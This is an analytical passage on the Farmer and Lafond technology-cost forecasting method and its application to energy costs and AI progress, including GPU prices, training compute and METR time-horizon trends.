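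Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made a fuller comparison in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. For six energy technologies, they collected past expert forecasts, generated model forecasts from past data, and compared both with costs in 2019. The models did better overall, though both approaches tended to underestimate progress. In contrast, the 2016 method's hindcasts tended to overestimate progress at long horizons. The direction of the error seems to depend on the technologies studied, and recent energy technologies have improved unusually fast.

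Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) then applied the approach to the whole energy system in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. They forecast the costs of solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water) in three scenarios. Compared with staying on fossil fuels, a fast transition would probably save many trillions of dollars, even without counting climate damage. The estimate assumes that Wright's law is causal, so that faster deployment makes the equipment cheaper. If costs instead fell mainly with time, a slower transition would bring much the same price falls.

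Governments and climate researchers more often rely on integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy use and the climate together. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 of these models. In 85% of the scenarios, projected solar investment costs in 2040 were above the median forecast. Much of the difference came from outdated starting prices, and most scenarios agreed with the median once Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected for that. The scenarios still covered a much narrower range of outcomes than the statistical forecasts.

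Baumgärtner and Farmer also say that renewable costs have so far typically fallen within the 2016 method's 95% intervals. They do not say how many forecasts they counted, and "typically" could mean well under 95% of the time. Farmer is an author of nearly all the evaluations described here, and Way, who worked on the comparison with experts, is a frequent collaborator of his. Lafond's *Forecasting technological progress* (2025) reviews a decade of the group's own work. The independent tests by Alberth and by Magee and others examined which law to use but did not test the error formula.

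### Splitting the cost into parts

A module forecast covers a shrinking part of what solar power costs. In 2023, the rest of a solar plant, including installation, permits and other equipment, cost between $300 and $900 per kilowatt, compared with $260 for the modules. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore forecast each part separately and combine them into the levelised cost, the average cost of a unit of electricity over a plant's life:

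levelised cost = (investment × capital recovery factor + yearly operating cost) / yearly output

The capital recovery factor is the share of the investment that the owner must pay investors each year to cover repayment and their return. It depends mainly on interest rates and the life of the plant. Baumgärtner and Farmer treat this factor and output per kilowatt as constant on average and concentrate on the investment.

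Solar module costs and other solar investment costs have both fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the cost of installing and connecting them has not fallen in almost three decades of data. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that bigger turbines are harder to install, which offsets any savings from installers' experience.

Extrapolating a technology's total cost can give too low a forecast when the cost of one component stays flat. Suppose a turbine costs $800 per kilowatt and its installation $450. If only the turbine gets cheaper, by 4% a year, the total falls by about 2.6% in the first year. Extending that rate for 30 years gives a total of about $570. Forecasting the two parts separately and adding them gives about $685, and the total can never drop below $450. The error would be hard to spot in a short price history because the total's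 rate of decline slows gradually.

Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour (in 2020 dollars) in 2050 and eventually settle near $35. Their median forecast for solar is about $8, or $12 to $15 if they use Wright's law and assume that deployment slows. They take the size of the errors from the 2016 method but drop its assumption that every cost follows the same kind of process. In their model, wind installation costs return towards a fixed average, and roughly half of any deviation disappears each year.

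They tested the wind result by holding out the latest data and forecasting it, and the forecasts were statistically consistent with the actual data. For the worldwide trends in module and turbine costs, they relied on the earlier tests of many technologies, because two short series are too few for a meaningful test.

The estimated long-run floor for wind power costs already looks doubtful. Dardour and Zamora put the average cost of new onshore wind power in 2025 at $33 per megawatt-hour, slightly below that floor. However, the two figures average costs differently and are probably in dollars of different years. IRENA gives more weight to countries that build more, and China, whose turbines cost about a third as much as Western ones, accounted for three quarters of new wind capacity that year. Installation and related costs also range from $200 to $1,500 per kilowatt across countries, so a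 shift in where companies build wind farms could change the world average substantially without any change in the technology.

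## Use in forecasting AI progress

Many AI forecasters extrapolate exponential trends, but few seem to cite Farmer and Lafond's paper. One of the few discussions that uses it is an online forum debate about whether economic history points to a singularity (a period of explosively fast growth). One commenter wrote that many of the paper's cost curves looked like S-curves. Another thought only a few did, and both agreed that nobody could settle this by eye. The first commenter suspected that overlapping S-curves in different industries often add up to what looks like steady exponential progress. The paper's test doesn't rule this out, because most of its data series are too short to show a full S-curve.

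Farmer also discussed forecasting at length on the podcast Hear This Idea. The reading list for the episode, *Doyne Farmer on Complexity and Predicting Technological Progress*, includes the 2016 paper, but the episode applies these methods to energy and climate change. Farmer describes an earlier project that shows why an imprecise forecast can still be useful. In the 1970s, he and some friends hid a computer in their clothes to predict roulette. It couldn't pick the winning number, but it could identify about eight numbers that were very unlikely to win, which gave them an edge of about 20% over the casino.

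The 2016 paper seems to have had little direct influence on AI forecasting. AI researchers who draw on this group's work tend to cite its 2013 comparison of forecasting laws instead. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) cites the 2013 study for the claim that a simple exponential often captures technological progress surprisingly well, and argues that AI needs a comparable model. His reference list does not include Farmer and Lafond, whose preprint had come out earlier that year. The research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) also lists the 2013 study. Whether the 2016 paper's method would work for AI depends on what the forecaster is trying to predict.

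### The price of computation

Computing costs are the closest match to the paper's data, which include transistors, hard drives and DRAM. Most AI now runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measures how NVIDIA's datacenter chips changed from the mid-2000s to 2025.

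| Measure | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit calculations per second | 1.43 | 62% |
| 32-bit calculations per second | 1.67 | 51% |
| 64-bit calculations per second | 2.05 to 3.79 | 20% to 40% |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29 to 3.41 | about 23% |
| Release price | 5.03 | 15% |
| Power consumption | 15 | 5% |

Buyers care about calculations per dollar, so the growth in price must be subtracted from the growth in speed. At 16 bits, speed doubles every 1.43 years and price every 5.03 years, so calculations per dollar double about 0.50 times a year (1/1.43 − 1/5.03). The price of a calculation would then halve every two years, a drift of about −0.35. This is similar to the drift of the faster-improving electronics in the 2016 data, where the volatility would typically be about 0.28. The calculation is rough because it assumes that both rates describe the same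 chips, and prices rose almost twice as fast for the best chips as for the whole range.

Changing the definition of GPU progress could nearly double a forecaster's estimate of the drift or cut it roughly in half. Some estimates combine 16-bit calculations with less precise 4-bit ones, which Del Sozzo and colleagues say nearly doubles the apparent rate. Studies that cover a wider range of devices report 16-bit growth 26 to 37 percentage points lower than theirs. The 16-bit record is also less than ten years long, because NVIDIA's chips have handled 16-bit numbers in hardware only since 2016.

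The method could also be used to forecast the price of using AI. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given level of performance with a language model has fallen exponentially. This measure holds performance fixed, so it avoids the problem of changing quality in the 2016 data. The same study found that scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, improved about half as fast at a fixed cost of running the models as they did overall.

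Even a good forecast of computing prices does not establish what computers will be able to do. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) put very little weight on predicting the date of human-level AI by extrapolating hardware trends until they matched the brain's computing power. Estimates of that power differed by many orders of magnitude, and most of the AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck.

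### Training compute and budgets

Training compute is the number of calculations that developers use to create an AI system. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that training compute had doubled about every six months since deep learning took off around 2010, compared with every 20 months before. Cheaper chips can explain only a fraction of these two doublings a year. If they account for half a doubling, larger budgets must account for most of the other one and a half.

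Spending cannot outgrow the economy forever, so when Epoch AI projected compute from 2022, it assumed that the fast growth would eventually slow to something closer to Moore's law. It gave 75% weight to a scenario in which the fast growth lasted about eight more years, 20% to twelve years and 5% to eighteen. The median projection for the largest training run in 2030 was about 10^28.7 calculations, with a range from 10^26.7 to 10^29.5.

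The range in Epoch AI's projection extends much further below the median than above it, because the projection allows for a slowdown. Farmer and Lafond's model has a constant drift, so it would centre the forecast on continued fast growth, with a range that is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's projection treats budgets more realistically, but its weights are judgements that nobody has tested on past data.

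### METR's time horizon

Capabilities are harder to put on a scale than prices. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system, it then fits a curve of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon is the task length at which p is one half, so its base-2 logarithm is α/β. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

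Later estimates show faster growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the task suite and compared the old and new versions for the years since 2023. In November 2026, METR published another update with much longer tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), that update found that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

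| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| From 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| From 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Even the slowest of these rates, a drift of 1.19 a year, is outside the range of the 2016 data. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample, had a drift of about −0.84. The rate also seems to have risen within a few years, which is a problem for a method that assumes a constant drift. The forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, gives an example. When the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, or about half a working week, by the end of 2026.

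Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the change in test tasks. The middle two rows of the table cover the same years and mostly the same AI systems, but the new tasks give a shorter doubling time. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven systems that METR had measured on both versions. One doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Joining the two records without correcting for this would distort the estimated drift.

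Equal steps in human time may also not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but in a random walk fitted to the logarithm of the horizon, those two steps would count as the same amount of progress. Other statistical choices matter less. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), capping task lengths at eight hours lowers the estimated horizons by only 10 to 15%.

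It is also unclear how far the trend applies outside tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Even an accurate forecast of METR's measure could therefore be far off about work inside AI companies.

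Ordinary benchmark scores raise a simpler problem, because they cannot exceed 100%. A score of 80% can rise by at most 0.22 in natural-log units, so with a drift of 0.10 a year the forecast would pass 100% in just over two years. A random walk in the logarithm therefore cannot describe scores near the ceiling. Using the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), removes the ceiling, but the choice of scale affects the result. When Costa compared six systems on the knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor, the slope linking the two was 0.98 in log odds and 1.98 in logarithms.

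### What a short record costs

The error formula from the 2016 paper shows how much a short history widens a forecast's error range. The following illustration, which is not a forecast of AI, assumes a random walk with no carry-over between years and a horizon of six years.

| Yearly changes on record (m) | A = 6 + 36/m | Student t multiplier | 95% half-width, in log units | Factor either side of the median if K̂ = 0.30 |
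|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12.0 | 2.57 | 8.9 K̂ | 14 |
| 16 | 8.25 | 2.13 | 6.1 K̂ | 6 |
| 33 | 7.1 | 2.04 | 5.4 K̂ | 5 |

A series from 2019 to 2025 has six year-to-year changes, while the solar forecast used 33. With only six, the 95% interval runs from a fourteenth of the median forecast to 14 times the median.

Testing more AI systems each year would improve the estimate of the volatility, but the drift estimate would still depend on the first and last values, so only a longer record would make it more certain. Even if a forecaster with six years of data knew the volatility exactly, the interval's half-width would be 6.8 K. None of these intervals allows for a lasting change in the drift, which is what AI forecasters mainly disagree about.

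### Exponential or sigmoid

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau fitted METR's data at least as well as exponential growth did. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, to the horizons of 15 leading AI systems. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

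That comparison favours the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in the horizon itself, then used the same errors to compare the two curves. The few systems with the longest horizons dominate this measure. METR had instead fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable, and they call continued exponential growth plausible.

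The single sigmoid also implied a ceiling that later systems have exceeded. A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection point. The longest measured horizon was still only about five hours some months after June 2025, so the ceiling must have been below roughly ten hours. A horizon of a working week is far above that. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* had already objected that the next AI system after the analysis exceeded the curve.

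Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to refute. It multiplies a sigmoid for basic language ability by a term containing another sigmoid for reasoning, the step-by-step problem solving that developers began to train into their systems in 2024. They prove that a product of staggered sigmoids can grow roughly exponentially until the last one passes its inflection point, and then flattens. As with the forum commenter's overlapping S-curves, exponential progress on this view lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. Ge and colleagues' fit put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, but a defender of the general idea can always explain further growth by adding another sigmoid. The idea gives little help with forecasting unless there is a way to date the last sigmoid.

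Astral Codex Ten accepts that every exponential must end but argues that people tend to predict the end too early. One example is official forecasts of solar deployment, which repeatedly predicted that growth would level off. Growth in solar capacity has since slowed, which weakens the example. For a trend that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten suggests Lindy's law, under which the chance that a trend of age a lasts another b years is a/(a + b). After seven years of rapid AI progress, the chance of a change is 2/9, or 22%, within two years and 46% within six. The rule doesn't predict whether progress would then slow down or speed up, and its probabilities for AI are guesses rather than measured frequencies.

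A better approach is to model what drives the trend. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that horizons depend on training compute and on algorithms, and that better algorithms come from experiments that also need compute. If horizons and compute have both grown at constant rates, it follows that

growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of compute

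where c is a constant. Halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of the horizon. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, they estimated that AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend.

Compute and horizons grew together, but that does not show that one causes the other, just as with production and cost under Wright's law. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at two families of AI systems in which the algorithms stayed fixed while compute varied. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. The relationship is difficult to check on newer systems because companies often keep their compute secret. Of the 62 systems in Costa's audit, only seven had both a compute estimate and a METR horizon.

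Progress has since been faster than in either of Whitfill and colleagues' scenarios. Reaching a month of work, or about four working weeks, would take two more doublings, which at the latest rate would happen by mid-2027. Their model also assumes that compute, rather than research labour, limits progress, so it rules out a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If this acceleration continues, a constant-drift forecast would be too low.

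Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts support extending a trend when there is no specific reason to expect a change, since errors across 53 technologies grew much as a model with constant drift implies. But they selected technologies that had improved, and none of them improved as fast as METR's time horizon for AI. In long-range forecasts, costs tended to end up higher than predicted, which gives some support to those who expect a slowdown. Wind power also shows how a total cost can fall more slowly when one component stops getting cheaper, but neither finding indicates when AI progress would slow.

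The paper's testing procedure may be more useful to AI forecasters than its numbers. Hindcasts on many series could help decide between rival curves. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration. Collecting more benchmark results would not by itself solve this. METR's programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, and a single new AI system can raise scores on many benchmarks at once. Simulations that treated each benchmark as independent, as Farmer and Lafond treated each technology, would therefore overstate how conclusive the test was.
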